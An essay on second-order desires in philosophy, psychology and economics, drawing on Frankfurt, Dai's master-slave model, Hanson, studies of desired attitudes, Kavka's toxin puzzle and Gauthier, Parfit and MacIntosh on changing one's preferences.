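A recent economic model removes first-order preferences altogether. In Ji (2025), *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one had it. In the basic version, the agent doesn't care about outcomes and cares only about which option someone picks from which menu. The value of choosing x from menu A is

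V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v measures how good each option is according to the preference the agent thinks one ideally ought to have, and r(A) is a reference option for judging the choice. Say that coffee is worth 10 on the ideal ranking and beer is worth 4. An agent who takes the best option as the reference gives choosing coffee 10 − 10 = 0 and choosing beer 4 − 10 = −6, so a choice can bring guilt but never pride. If the reference is the worst option, coffee scores 6 and beer 0, and a choice can bring pride but never guilt.

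Because this agent has no first-order preferences, its second-order preferences cannot be a sign of first-order conflict. But conflict returns when Ji models pride more realistically. Someone who expects to be selfish but thinks fairness is better might be proud of choosing a fair division of money over a selfish one. If a third division gives both people more than either of the others would, choosing it is easy, and the person may take no pride in it, since it no longer means giving up selfishness for fairness. Being proud of one's preferences may require some temptation to have worse ones, even if ranking preferences doesn't.

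Ji also distinguishes preferences from desires, using the example of a woman who finds the dishes unwashed. She may be upset that they are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. In the last case, she wishes his preferences were different, which shows that people also have preferences about *other people's* preferences. A parent who wants a child to prefer homework to television needn't have conflicting preferences about either.

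### Heroin, a closeted man and two boxes

An online discussion of second-order desires tested the idea on several cases. In one, someone wishes she liked a soft drink. Three of the others are closer to inner struggle.

A woman addicted to heroin, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, wants it, is upset that she wants it, and may go into rehab to stop wanting it. One participant proposed testing what is behind her wish by imagining a new kind of heroin that doesn't damage her health or take away her motivation to pursue her other goals. Wanting this heroin would probably upset her much less. If so, her wish not to want heroin comes from her wish for health and for whatever else she is losing to heroin. The conflict is then between the craving and these other goals, and her second-order desire results from that conflict.

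A gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong is attracted to a friend and desperately wants not to be. His desires have the same structure as the addict's, but most readers will feel differently about him. In the addict's case it is natural to say that the second-order desire expresses who she really is. In his case it seems more like something his upbringing has attached to him. Pomona College course notes on Frankfurt ask students to think of someone who would be more free acting on first-order desires than on second-order ones, and he is a good candidate. Watson's theory has room for him, since it treats aversions that rest only on upbringing as no more a person's own values than appetites are. (Whether people in general locate the true self in second-order desires is partly an empirical question, and the title of Knobe (2024), *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*,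 gives one answer.)

One participant suggested that the man fundamentally wants to do the right thing, and wants to stop being gay only because he mistakenly believes that being gay is wrong. If he lost that belief, his attraction would remain but he would no longer wish to change. This is plausible, and it makes his wish a derived preference resting on a false belief. But he can still have a conflict now, because while he holds the belief, his desire to do right conflicts with his desire for his friend. Another participant imagined a second gay man who also feels disgust at his attraction but wants to be rid of the disgust. The two men have the same conflicting feelings but opposite second-order desires, so the first-order conflict alone doesn't determine which change a person will want.

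In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and people who take both get 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, which is a good argument for taking one box. But the money is already in place, and taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, so there is also a good argument for taking both. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right.

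A reader from the discussion's parent community is convinced that she should take one box in Newcomb's problem. She suspects that she would want both if they were in front of her, regards this as irrational, and wants to want only one. Her conflict is between a judgement she makes now and a desire she expects to have later. The dieter at noon has a similar conflict, but is more likely to face the temptation.

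A small change to the case removes the conflict. Someone who is convinced that taking both boxes is right once the money is in place can still wish, before the prediction, to become a person who will want to take only one. She wants only money, and the predictor would then fill the closed box. The inequality about meat and fish doesn't apply to her, because the predictor rewards people for what they are disposed to want.

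### When second-order desires agree with first-order ones

One participant who replied to these cases suspected that "most" cases of wanting to want are better described as internal conflict, in which one part of a person wishes that other parts with different wants weren't there. This version of the conflict view is more cautious than the claim Christiano's respondent made about every wish to change, and it fits the heroin addict well.

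Another participant went further and proposed doing without second-order desires entirely. On this view, people have conflicting first-order desires and a general desire for consistency, and "I want to want X" means that they want two incompatible things and know which one they are supposed to want. The proposal is simple, but a general desire for consistency doesn't explain why people want the conflict to end in a particular way. The heroin addict could become consistent by losing all interest in her health and enjoying heroin without regret, but she isn't hoping for that. The proposal also doesn't explain Frankfurt's physician, whose desires are consistent until he gets his wish.

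A third reply was that a perfectly rational agent would have no higher-order wants. If a nasty drink reduces its enjoyment by 1 unit and raises its alertness by 2, the agent adds these up and drinks. It has no further wish to want the drink, because it already wants the drink overall. This is right about many everyday cases, including some in which people scold themselves for not wanting to do something they have good reason to do, but it is too strong as a general claim. An agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, and that will otherwise take both boxes, has a reason to change what it will want. More calculation at the moment of choice is no substitute for that change.

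The strongest objection to any simple link between second-order desire and conflict is that our first- and second-order desires can agree. Most people don't want heroin, and they also don't want to want it. The participant who pointed this out thought that the vast majority of our desires have this kind of second-order support. Examples usually feature addicts because nobody notices a second-order desire that is already satisfied. Frankfurt remarks that some people are moved by kindness when they want to be, without forethought or self-control. Watson mentions the discomfort many of us would feel at the thought of losing hunger altogether and living on tasteless capsules. Someone who feels this discomfort wants to eat and is also glad to want to.

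These cases refute the claim that every second-order desire reveals a conflict. They don't refute the conflict view itself, which is about wanting one's values to *change*, since people who already approve of their desires mostly want to keep them. But wanting to keep a desire is closer to wanting a change than it sounds. The willing addict would act to strengthen a fading craving, and the admirer of Sparta wants to care more about something they already care about. Both want a change, but one of degree, in a direction they already approve of.

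Second-order desires can also come first and cause a conflict later. *Stanovich on CEV*, a post about the work of the psychologist Keith Stanovich, describes a smoker who prefers to smoke but wishes they preferred not to. It says that this second-order preference can then become a "motivational competitor" to the first-order one. A smoker who reads about lung disease might begin with a mild wish to want cigarettes less and only months later struggle over each one. The post also raises the worry that an apparent second-order preference may be only a belief that it is good to think smoking is bad, in which case the smoker may not want to change at all.

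One participant tried to list every possible explanation for people wanting to want something they don't want. They might consist of two agents, one of which wants the other to change. They might value the wanting itself, or some result of it other than getting the thing. They might want the thing to change so that they would like it. Or they might be using "want" in an informal sense that decision theory doesn't capture. The participant asked whether the list was complete. Even if it isn't, only the first possibility on it is a conflict between parts of a person. The physician, for example, values the craving for one of its results, understanding his patients.

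Someone with a second-order desire cares about which desires they have. If Frankfurt is right, a person who wants a desire to move them to act already has that desire, at least weakly, and if something else moves them instead, they have competing desires. To show that they also have conflicting preferences, one would have to show that the person, or some part of them, also ranks the two courses of action in the opposite order.

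## Whether the conflict is between conscious and unconscious preferences

Christiano's respondent suggested that the unconscious is the part of a person that ranks the two dinners in the opposite order. This familiar idea would help the conflict view, because two parts of a person can hold opposite preferences even though one person cannot. But it is an additional claim, and it can be false of people who really are in conflict. Someone who looks at a cake and says "I want that, and I also want to lose weight" is torn and aware of both desires.

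### A model with two sub-agents

The programmer Wei Dai modeled the mind as two sub-agents in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), a post on LessWrong. The master stands for the unconscious parts of the mind and the slave for the conscious parts. Dai meant the model as a test for anyone who proposes to extract a single well-defined set of preferences from a human being.

The master wants health, sex, status and power, but the slave chooses everything the agent does and says. The master can only reward the slave with pleasure, punish it with pain, or rewrite its fundamental preferences. The slave wants pleasure, wants to avoid pain, and wants whatever else the master has most recently made it want. It normally doesn't notice the master's activity, so its interests seem to change for no reason.

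Suppose the master makes the slave obsessed with number theory to gain status. The slave works hard and sincerely tells people that it loves mathematics for its own sake. Years later, politics offers more status, and the master rewrites the slave's preferences again. The slave suddenly realises that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy.

The model would explain several puzzling things. Most of us like pleasure but don't want a machine that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres all day, and we can't quite say why. In the model, the master gives the slave an aversion to such machines because someone attached to one has little chance of gaining status or power. People who seek power for altruistic reasons also often lose their altruism once their power is secure. According to Dai, they can be honest about their reasons beforehand because the slave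 doesn't know what its altruism is for.

The model is less helpful with the reluctant eater. Dai notes that it ignores akrasia, or weakness of will. The slave acts on whatever preferences it has, so while it loves number theory it has no reason to wish that it didn't. It doesn't know that it disagrees with the master about whether mathematics matters apart from status. If the slave enjoys food and the master has also made it want to be thin, the slave is torn, but both preferences are its own and it is aware of both. So in Dai's model, an unconscious conflict need not produce a wish to change, and such a wish can come from a conscious conflict.

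Commenters doubted that people have a master at all. One argued that the real master is evolution, and that no part of the mind can switch pain off when that would be useful, since otherwise torture wouldn't hurt. The same commenter thought a status-seeking master would be unlikely to choose mathematics. More likely, the commenter thought, people become obsessed with odd subjects because humans tend to concentrate on whatever their society encourages, which helps them acquire skills. Another reader reported losing interest in computer games when "my master" realised that they brought no real-world status. Somebody replied, "I strongly suspect that was you, not your master." It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, because under the model the master could be behind almost any change of interests.

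### Whose preferences count

Dai's main question was whose preferences one should extract from such an agent, and the post considers three answers.

If we treat the agent as a single individual, its fundamental preferences are the master's. The slave's love of number theory is then a derived preference of the whole agent, even though it feels fundamental to the slave. Any mind contains subroutines with goals of their own, and we don't usually count those goals as what the person really wants.

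We could instead count only the slave's preferences. The slave is conscious and the master is not, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave also runs the agent's daily life and could act on its values before the master changes them. But the same agent would then count as a lover of mathematics one year and a philanthropist the next, which seemed wrong to Dai. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that people fall in love partly by chance and, on reflection, still want the person they fell in love with.

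The third answer is a compromise between the two sets of preferences. Dai associated it with Robin Hanson but wasn't sure of the reason for it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had already defended the conscious side in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), a response to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argued that much talk about self-control problems reflects what people are supposed to say and not a real inner conflict. A man who loses his family because of his drinking can keep drinking whatever he says about it, but he gets some sympathy if he calls himself a fool and horrifies people if he says he prefers whiskey to his wife and children.

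Alexander called this the Cynic's Theory and objected that the wishes are usually sincere. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters don't start eating cupcakes as soon as they are alone. A cynic can reply that people deceive others best when they have first deceived themselves. But then, Alexander argued, the cynic agrees with the ordinary "Naive" view that the conscious mind decides what a person says and the unconscious mind decides what the person does. They differ only about which preference to call real. Alexander chose the conscious one, because conscious minds have experiences, are informed by morality, and can be rational.

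Alexander later added that the unconscious can't keep a bargain and often has only urges, which are not preferences. When he is on a diet and sees a cookie, he is tempted to eat it. With no cookie in sight, he would have no urge to press a button that sent one from the shop straight to his stomach, and he would gladly press a button that removed the temptation. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would refuse to have that ambition removed. If this is right, the dieter, much like Watson's squash player, has a preference and an urge rather than two conflicting preferences. A reader objected that people who crave heroin will invent new ways of getting it, which looks a lot like pursuing a goal. Alexander's test seems to work for cookies but not for every craving.

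Hanson replied that Alexander had misremembered his position. He said he wanted people to find a compromise between the conflicting parts of themselves, and hadn't argued that the unconscious is right and the conscious mind wrong. Another commenter found it bizarre to identify with the conscious mind, since it is such a small part of a person. Alexander gave the example of the night before a job interview, when he wants to sleep but something keeps him up worrying and watching television. The commenter replied that sometimes the conscious goals are best and sometimes the unconscious ones are. Alexander's example is a good reason not to obey every urge, but neither Hanson nor the commenter had recommended doing so.

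Alexander's examples may also make his position look better than it is. In research that Knobe summarises, people judge which side of an inner conflict belongs to a person's true self. When Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't, many people think the craving isn't part of her true self. When heroin disgusts her but she wishes it didn't because her friends all use it, people tend to count the disgust as part of her true self, even though she rejects it on reflection. So people seem to base the judgement on what they consider good.

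Knobe therefore recommends a case in which neither side is good or bad. Sandra feels drawn to one university subject but concludes, whenever she thinks about it, that she ought to study another. Most people identify her true self with the *unreflective* desire. Knobe doesn't say in the summary how large these differences are, and they concern how people judge others, not what is going on in Sandra's mind. Still, they suggest that in Alexander's cases the conscious side feels more like the real person mainly because the alternatives are drinking and procrastination.

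### Why people might want to want something else

In *Wanting To Want*, Hanson proposed a reason why our wants differ from the wants we wish we had. His example is attraction. Most people care a great deal about looks, but many wish they cared more about intelligence.

Hanson begins with an example of people grabbing fruit from the same pile. If you can't see colours well, you should pay less attention to colour, because those who see it better will get the fruit with the best colours. It makes sense to give more weight to the qualities you are better at detecting. Almost anyone can tell who is pretty, but it is harder to tell who is clever, and being able to do so suggests that you are clever yourself. Caring a lot about intelligence therefore makes you look good, and Hanson writes that "we want to want what makes us look good to others." So evolution may have built us to exaggerate how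 much we care about intelligence, and to believe the exaggeration.

This explains why the wished-for preference is often the more respectable one. Hanson adds that it need not be the morally better one, since it isn't obvious that choosing partners for their intelligence is more virtuous than choosing them for their looks. But the theory covers only some wishes. A person can wish they liked whisky less because it is expensive, without wanting to impress anyone. And if Hanson is right, evolution has mainly kept people unaware of how strong their preference for looks is. They often know that they have it, and Hanson says that it disturbs them to see how much they care.

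### Explanations without an unconscious preference

A review from the John Templeton Foundation (2020) defines self-control, to a first approximation, as the ability to resolve certain motivational conflicts adequately. This definition does not require one side of the conflict to be unconscious, and several explanations of the same behaviour do not involve an unconscious preference.

The simplest explanation is that the person has two conscious desires. A commenter on Alexander's post put off homework because they wanted to *have done* it but didn't want to *be doing* it, which they didn't find so mysterious. They compared themselves to a hungry rat that has to cross an electrified floor to reach food. If hunger causes 1 unit of pain in the first hour, 2 in the second, and so on, and crossing causes 5, a sensible rat crosses immediately and suffers 5 units. A less sensible rat waits until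 its hunger hurts as much as the shock would, so it suffers 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units before it crosses and 5 more on the way. Both rats dislike hunger and shocks equally and differ only in how well they plan, so the second rat's delay isn't evidence of a hidden wish to stay hungry.

A person's preferences can also reverse over time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward loses value steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that. A common formula is

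V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of the reward, A is its full value, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, a dessert is worth 5, and skipping it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later. Ten days before the meal, the dessert is worth 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and the benefit 10/14 ≈ 0.71, so the person plans to skip dessert. At the table, the dessert is worth 5 and the benefit 10/4 = 2.5, so they order it. If each day of delay reduced value by the same percentage, this reversal couldn't happen, because waiting would shrink both values in the same proportion.

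The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a planner, who cares about the whole lifetime, and a series of doers, who each exist for a single period and care only about that period's pleasures. The planner can restrain the doers with rules or by making indulgence less pleasant, for instance through guilt. Like Dai's, this is a model of inner conflict, but the doer needn't be unconscious. People who freeze their credit card in a block of ice usually know that they want to spend and are trying to stop themselves.

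The wish may also come from a single preference that is changing, rather than from two that conflict. Someone who has begun to find horror films tiresome might say they wish they liked them less, and may be describing a change already under way.

Wanting to commit oneself in advance doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Dean (2022) notes in *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides, that people who suffer from temptation should want to commit themselves if they foresee it and are certain about the future. But hyperbolic discounting also predicts that people will want to commit themselves.

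A better test is to offer the commitment while the temptation is present, for example by offering to take away a dessert that is already on the table. Somebody whose preference has reversed will refuse, because at that moment they rank dessert first. By the next morning they will have returned to their old ranking, which wouldn't happen if their taste were evolving. Somebody with two desires at once, or with a planner and a doer, may accept with relief even while reaching for the spoon. In the planner and doer model, resisting without help also takes effort or guilt, so people should sometimes pay to avoid a temptation they would have resisted anyway.

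An unconscious preference should be detectable in what people say about their behaviour. In the comments on *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), a post that builds on Dai's model, Alexander predicted that people's conscious reasons would be only loosely related to their decisions and would often be justifications made up afterwards. He contrasted this with the view that consciousness exists for reflection, which he thought implied that people's stated reasons should always be correct. The commenter who held that view denied the implication and compared consciousness to a business park where the public relations department has its headquarters but many other things happen too.

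This weakens the test, since both sides expect some false justifications. A person who often misstates their reasons may not have a second set of preferences driving their behaviour, because habit, tiredness and bad planning would also produce it. One reader described days of doing very little and not caring, which seemed to follow eating too much sugar. Another said that akrasia showed only that she was sometimes conflicted, not that she had two minds.

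Obsessive-compulsive disorder shows that inferring preferences from behaviour can be misleading. According to Alexander's commenters, Caplan regards compulsive hand-washing as a preference because people would stop if someone held a gun to their head. One commenter answered that a person with a broken foot might also climb the stairs at gunpoint. Another, who has the disorder, described having to touch a red dish on the way out of the back door to keep their mother from dying, despite knowing that the dish had nothing to do with it. This commenter is in conflict with a compulsion that they are fully aware of and don't seem to value at all.

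### Experiments on wanting other attitudes

Psychologists have tested whether people who want a different attitude feel conflicted. DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *Wanting other attitudes*, asked people for their actual attitude to something, such as exercise, and for the attitude they would like to have. They also measured two kinds of ambivalence. Subjective ambivalence is how conflicted, confused or undecided a person feels. Objective ambivalence is how far the person has both positive and negative reactions. If P and N are the strengths of these reactions, each from 0 to 8, it equals

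(P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

Someone with strong reactions on both sides, say 6 and 6, scores 6. Someone who is entirely positive, with 8 and 0, scores −4.

DeMarree and colleagues tested whether the gap between actual and desired attitudes predicts *feeling* conflicted among people whose reactions are equally mixed. They measured the gap in five of their six studies and manipulated it in the other. The last column below gives the increase in felt conflict, on a nine-point scale, associated with each additional point of gap, after adjusting for how mixed people's reactions were (objective ambivalence).

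| Participants | Topic | Increase per point of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 133 Stanford students | Exercise | 0.58 |
| 105 Ohio State students | Ten topics, from abortion to Walmart | 0.37 |
| 122 Ohio State students | Safe sex | 0.46 |
| 90 US adults, recruited online | A tax on junk food | Gap manipulated |
| 135 Stanford students and staff | Exercise | 0.29 |
| 288 Texas Tech students | Abortion | 0.50 |

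These are moderate effects. At 0.5 per point, a person who wants their attitude to be four points different would feel about two points more conflicted than a similar person who wants no change. The safe-sex figure also adjusts for disagreement with a romantic partner, which is itself a source of felt conflict.

But people who dislike exercise tend to feel more conflicted and to have larger gaps between their actual and desired attitudes, so their actual attitude might explain part of the result. When the researchers adjusted for it, the figure in the first exercise study fell from 0.58 to 0.24, and the effect in the second was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect remained clear for abortion and for the ten topics together. The link between wanting another attitude and feeling conflicted is therefore fairly well supported in general, but less certain for exercise, which is perhaps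 the topic most like dieting.

In the study of ten topics, an average of about 53 per cent of participants wanted an attitude different from their own. Of these, 62 per cent wanted one on the same side of neutral as the one they already had. The figure was 91 per cent among those who wanted to see themselves differently. Like the admirers of Sparta, most of these people wanted a stronger or weaker version of their existing attitude rather than the opposite one.

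In the junk food experiment, participants read about the benefits of a tax and gave their opinion. The researchers then told some of them that people who shared their opinion tended to be independent thinkers and good managers of their own lives, and told the others the same about people with a different opinion. The second group reported a larger gap (1.61 points against 0.59) and more felt conflict (3.60 against 2.18). The feedback accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in felt conflict that the other factors in the analysis did not explain, but had no detectable effect on objective ambivalence.

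This result fits Hanson's suggestion that people want to want what reflects well on them. It is also a problem for the conflict view, because the participants seem to have come to want a different attitude without first having a matching mixture of positive and negative reactions. On this reading, wanting a different attitude can create a feeling of conflict, so the feeling needn't reveal an earlier conflict. However, the data fit the reverse order equally well, in which the feedback made people feel conflicted and the conflict made them want a different attitude. The two later studies in the series favoured the order in which the wish comes first, but they were correlational.

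None of the six studies tests whether a wish to change *always* comes with conflict, since an average can rise while many individuals feel no conflict. In a later survey of this research, *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies*, Wheeler and DeMarree (2019) describe someone about to try an unfamiliar restaurant who has a neutral attitude to it and would like a very positive one. Neither attitude is mixed, so the wish doesn't come from mixed feelings about the restaurant. Similarly, a person who mostly dislikes the city they live in may want to like it more without having many positive feelings about it.

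Wheeler and DeMarree also treat both attitudes as explicit. People report the attitude they have and the one they want, and Wheeler and DeMarree warn against confusing this with theories in which one attitude is conscious and the other is not. Their evidence therefore gives some support to the respondent's main claim, at least as a tendency, but almost no support to the guess about unconscious preferences. It can't rule them out either, because questionnaires wouldn't detect them. But people can evidently report both sides of many such conflicts, so an unconscious preference isn't needed to explain why they feel torn.

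People may attribute the conflict to the unconscious partly because they confuse automatic preferences with unconscious ones. The psychologist Xingyu Liu and colleagues suggest that first-order preferences operate automatically, while second-order preferences involve reflection. But an automatic preference can also originate in reflection. A workaholic's urge to keep working, for example, may have begun as a considered belief in hard work and later become a habit. They may now wish they could stop, but they know that they are answering email at midnight. Liu's dissertation, *Through the looking glass of choice*, argues that people's choices can hide this kind of conflict and offers initial evidence for a way to measure it.

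### Wanting to want, or believing one should

A person who says "I wish I liked exercise" might be lying to look good, or might sincerely mistake a belief that they *ought* to like it for a desire to like it. The post on Stanovich's work raised this worry about smokers. If the wish is only such a belief, the person may prefer staying on the sofa and have no conflicting preference.

We have good reason to expect some insincerity. Liu found that people claim to have more self-control when the person observing them might later cooperate with them. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) models an evaluator who values a choice both for its outcome and for what it reveals about the chooser's preferences. Anyone who expects to be evaluated this way has a reason to appear to have preferences the evaluator would value.

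Sincere reports can be mistaken too. In *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) argue that the feeling of having a preference depends on more than how strong the preference is and how easily it comes to mind. If that also holds for preferences about one's own attitudes, a person could feel certain that they want to like opera even though the desire is weak.

DeMarree and colleagues tested how far people's desired attitudes reflect a sense of obligation. They asked 107 Stanford students which attitude to capital punishment they would ideally like to have, which they felt they ought to have, and which they simply wanted to have. Both the ideal and the obligatory attitudes predicted the wanted one, the ideal about twice as strongly (coefficients of 0.63 and 0.28). In the study of ten topics, ideal and obligatory attitudes had an average correlation of 0.81. So people distinguish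 wanting an attitude from feeling obliged to have it, but the two usually coincide, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire which of them explains a particular wish.

Behavior is better evidence. Wheeler and DeMarree describe an experiment in which participants chose sweeteners and creamers for a cup of coffee before tasting it. Those who already liked coffee asked for fewer. Those who *wanted* to like it more than they did asked for more, especially if they were committed to that aim. They were making the coffee easier to like, which they had little reason to do if they only believed that they should like it. They may also have drunk more of it, but that result was only marginally significant.

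The attitudes people want to have also predict how their actual attitudes later change. *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2023) reports this result across five datasets. In the first experiment, 324 students in Canada and 700 in the United States read an interview with a fictitious politician that left out her political views. After forming an opinion of her, they learned whether she shared or opposed their politics, and reported both their current attitude and the attitude they would like to have. The researchers then asked them to reconsider the thoughts they had written down about her earlier, but gave them no new information.

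This suggests that many of these wishes are sincere and have some effect, though a small one. In earlier work by DeMarree's group, the average correlation between desired attitudes and signs that people were pursuing them was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. The politician study also fits the idea of a single evolving preference, since a student who says they want to like her less may already be starting to.

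Two opposed preferences would be clearest in a person who wants to change and also tries not to. One LessWrong reader hated procrastinating but avoided trying techniques against it, for fear that they would work. Asked why, the reader said that at some level they wanted to waste time on the internet instead of working. This person seems to prefer changing to not changing and also the reverse, which is the kind of conflict the respondent had in mind. But the reader could describe both preferences, so neither was unconscious.

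## Value changes that serve the values a person already has

The online discussion of second-order desires that featured the heroin addict opened with a milder case, about Mountain Dew. The woman who described it asked readers to suppose that she was very sleepy and wanted to be alert. Mountain Dew contains caffeine, but fizzy drinks hurt her mouth, and trying to develop a taste for them had only made her dislike them more. She didn't want the drink, but she wanted to want it, because then she could drink it and wake up.

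Suppose that being alert is worth 2 to her and the taste is worth −3. Drinking is then worth 2 − 3 = −1 and leaving the can shut is worth 0, so she leaves it shut. If she came to like the taste, so that it was worth 1, drinking would be worth 2 + 1 = 3. She can see that this would be better by her current preferences, because she already likes being alert and likes pleasant tastes. No part of her needs to prefer drinking it as it tastes to her now.

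The participant who thought a perfectly rational agent would have no higher-order wants counted the taste as a loss of only 1. Drinking is then worth 2 − 1 = 1, so she should drink even if her taste doesn't change. But she would still be better off liking the taste, because the drink would then be worth 3 to her instead of 1.

Whether she should try to acquire the taste depends on what it takes. If she had to drink ten practice cans on days when she was already wide awake, and lost 3 on each can, she would need ten sleepy days with a gain of 3 each to break even.

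The inequality about meat and fish doesn't rule out her wish, because it assumes that outcomes depend only on what an agent does, and here the same act has a better outcome if she likes the taste. But a taste for fizzy drinks barely counts as a value. A flat drink with the same caffeine might have suited her as well, so perhaps she wants a different drink more than a change in her tastes. A better test is a case in which the reward depends on the value itself.

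### Rewards for holding a value

Suppose the agent values meat at 10 and fish at 6. A fishing company offers a prize worth 10 to anyone who sincerely comes to prefer fish, and it can reliably check who does. If the agent takes a pill that swaps its two values, it will eat fish from then on and win the prize. By its present values, that is worth 6 + 10 = 16, compared with 10 for eating meat without the prize.

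More generally, let u be the agent's present utility function and v the one it might adopt, with a(u) and a(v) the acts they would lead to. If the reward for holding v is worth R by the agent's present values, adopting v pays when

R > u(a(u)) − u(a(v))

The right-hand side of the inequality is never negative, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. The agent prefers meat to fish until it swallows the pill, and it swallows the pill because its single consistent ranking, which includes the reward, favors doing so.

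In ordinary life, people can sometimes benefit from changing what they want. MacIntosh (1993) gives several examples in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, including "You'd win more if you didn't want to win so badly." Imagine a tennis player who tenses up at match point because winning matters so much to her. She wants to care less about winning because she wants to win. The value she would like to weaken is also her reason for weakening it, so it is hard to see what other preference it could conflict with.

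More often, a desire gives people a reason to keep it. Pruss, a philosopher who is afraid of dogs, says his desire to avoid loose dogs gives him a motive not to get over his fear, because if he did, he would end up near more dogs. But he adds that the same kind of reasoning can lead a smoker who doesn't want to die of lung cancer to try to stop wanting to smoke. The smoker and the tennis player both reason about which desires would serve their goals, but the smoker probably has conflicting desires and the tennis player need not. So the wish to change doesn't by itself show whether a person's desires conflict.

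### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers to pay for an attitude alone, in this case an intention. He shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin, and if you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before the time comes to drink it.

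The million is harder to win than it sounds. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, then at midnight you don't intend to drink. The contract also rules out workarounds, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away your savings if you fail to drink. Kavka concluded that people's intentions depend on their reasons for acting, so they can't intend whatever it would benefit them to intend, just as they can't believe whatever they would like to believe.

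Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and the illness is worth -5. Even if you could only have the intention by actually drinking the toxin, you would end up with 95 instead of 0. So you have an excellent reason to want the intention, and you would hire a hypnotist to give it to you if the contract allowed it, even though you always prefer not drinking to drinking. You may be very frustrated as midnight approaches, but so is an insomniac who can't fall asleep, and nobody would say that the insomniac secretly wants to stay awake. Kavka's puzzle is about whether you can acquire the attitude, while the conflict view is about what wanting to acquire it shows.

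### Gauthier, Parfit and MacIntosh

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that cases like this show something wrong with the usual account of rational action. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts David Hume's story about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crops ripen first wants help, which the neighbour will give only in return for a sincere assurance of help the following week. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about the neighbour, and is a poor liar. If the neighbour's help is worth 10 to the first farmer and returning it costs 4, a farmer who would return the help gains 6, while one who wouldn't can't give the assurance and harvests alone.

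Gauthier's general policy for such cases is called constrained maximisation. People who follow it keep mutually beneficial agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them more, and otherwise do whatever serves their interests best. The farmer can follow it without starting to care about the neighbour. According to Gauthier, the farmer should compare whole courses of action, and the best one he can choose is to give the assurance and then honour it, so he has a reason to help the neighbour even after his own crops are in.

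Derek Parfit (2001) disagreed, arguing in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug is rational, but while insane he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit finds it hard to believe that burning them is rational merely because the madness is useful. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, similarly argues that having a rational intention to drink the toxin wouldn't make it rational to drink it.

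In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) proposed a third answer, changing the agent's preferences rather than the theory of rational action. Philosophers usually recognise three reasons for preferring something: it is objectively valuable, it has a property one already prefers things to have, or it would help bring about something one already prefers. MacIntosh adds a fourth, that *preferring it* would help bring about something one already prefers. The farmer should therefore come to prefer returning the help, and when the time comes he will return it because he wants to.

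On this account, the new preference is fundamental even though the reason for acquiring it was instrumental. The farmer wouldn't be helping as a means to anything, since he already has what he wanted. MacIntosh also thinks people should change their preferences as little as possible. Someone who accepts the billionaire's offer should come to prefer only the nausea that comes with this deal, not nausea in general.

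Kavka called changes of this kind a corruption, because they lead people to do things that their original preferences count against. MacIntosh replies that those same preferences make the change rational, so they can't be used to condemn it. This seems right about the decision to change, but it leaves open Parfit's question about the later act, since the farmer's original preferences favoured being a person who helps, not the helping itself.

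Despite their disagreement, Gauthier, Parfit and MacIntosh all think it can be rational to want a disposition one doesn't have because having it would be advantageous. Kavka also accepted that it can be rational to *arrange* to become different. None of them needs to assume that the person already prefers, consciously or unconsciously, what the new disposition would lead them to do.

### Gandhi and the carrots

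These examples involve modest sacrifices, such as a day's illness or a week's work. The calculation in the meat and fish example also applies when much more is at stake and there is no prize. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him willing to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to be killed.

A participant in another online discussion wasn't sure that such a refusal makes sense if you will approve of the change in your preferences afterwards. Suppose somebody announces that tonight they will make you want to kill puppies. You object now, but by tomorrow you won't, and your future self is the one who will have to live in the resulting world.

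One reply described a pill that makes people look forward to suicide and then die happy. The questioner wouldn't take it either, but said this was because they preferred more happiness in total, which the pill would cut short. Another reply granted that you will be happier with your new preferences, but asked "so what?" Tomorrow's happiness gives you a reason today only if you care about it today, and you may care about puppies as well.

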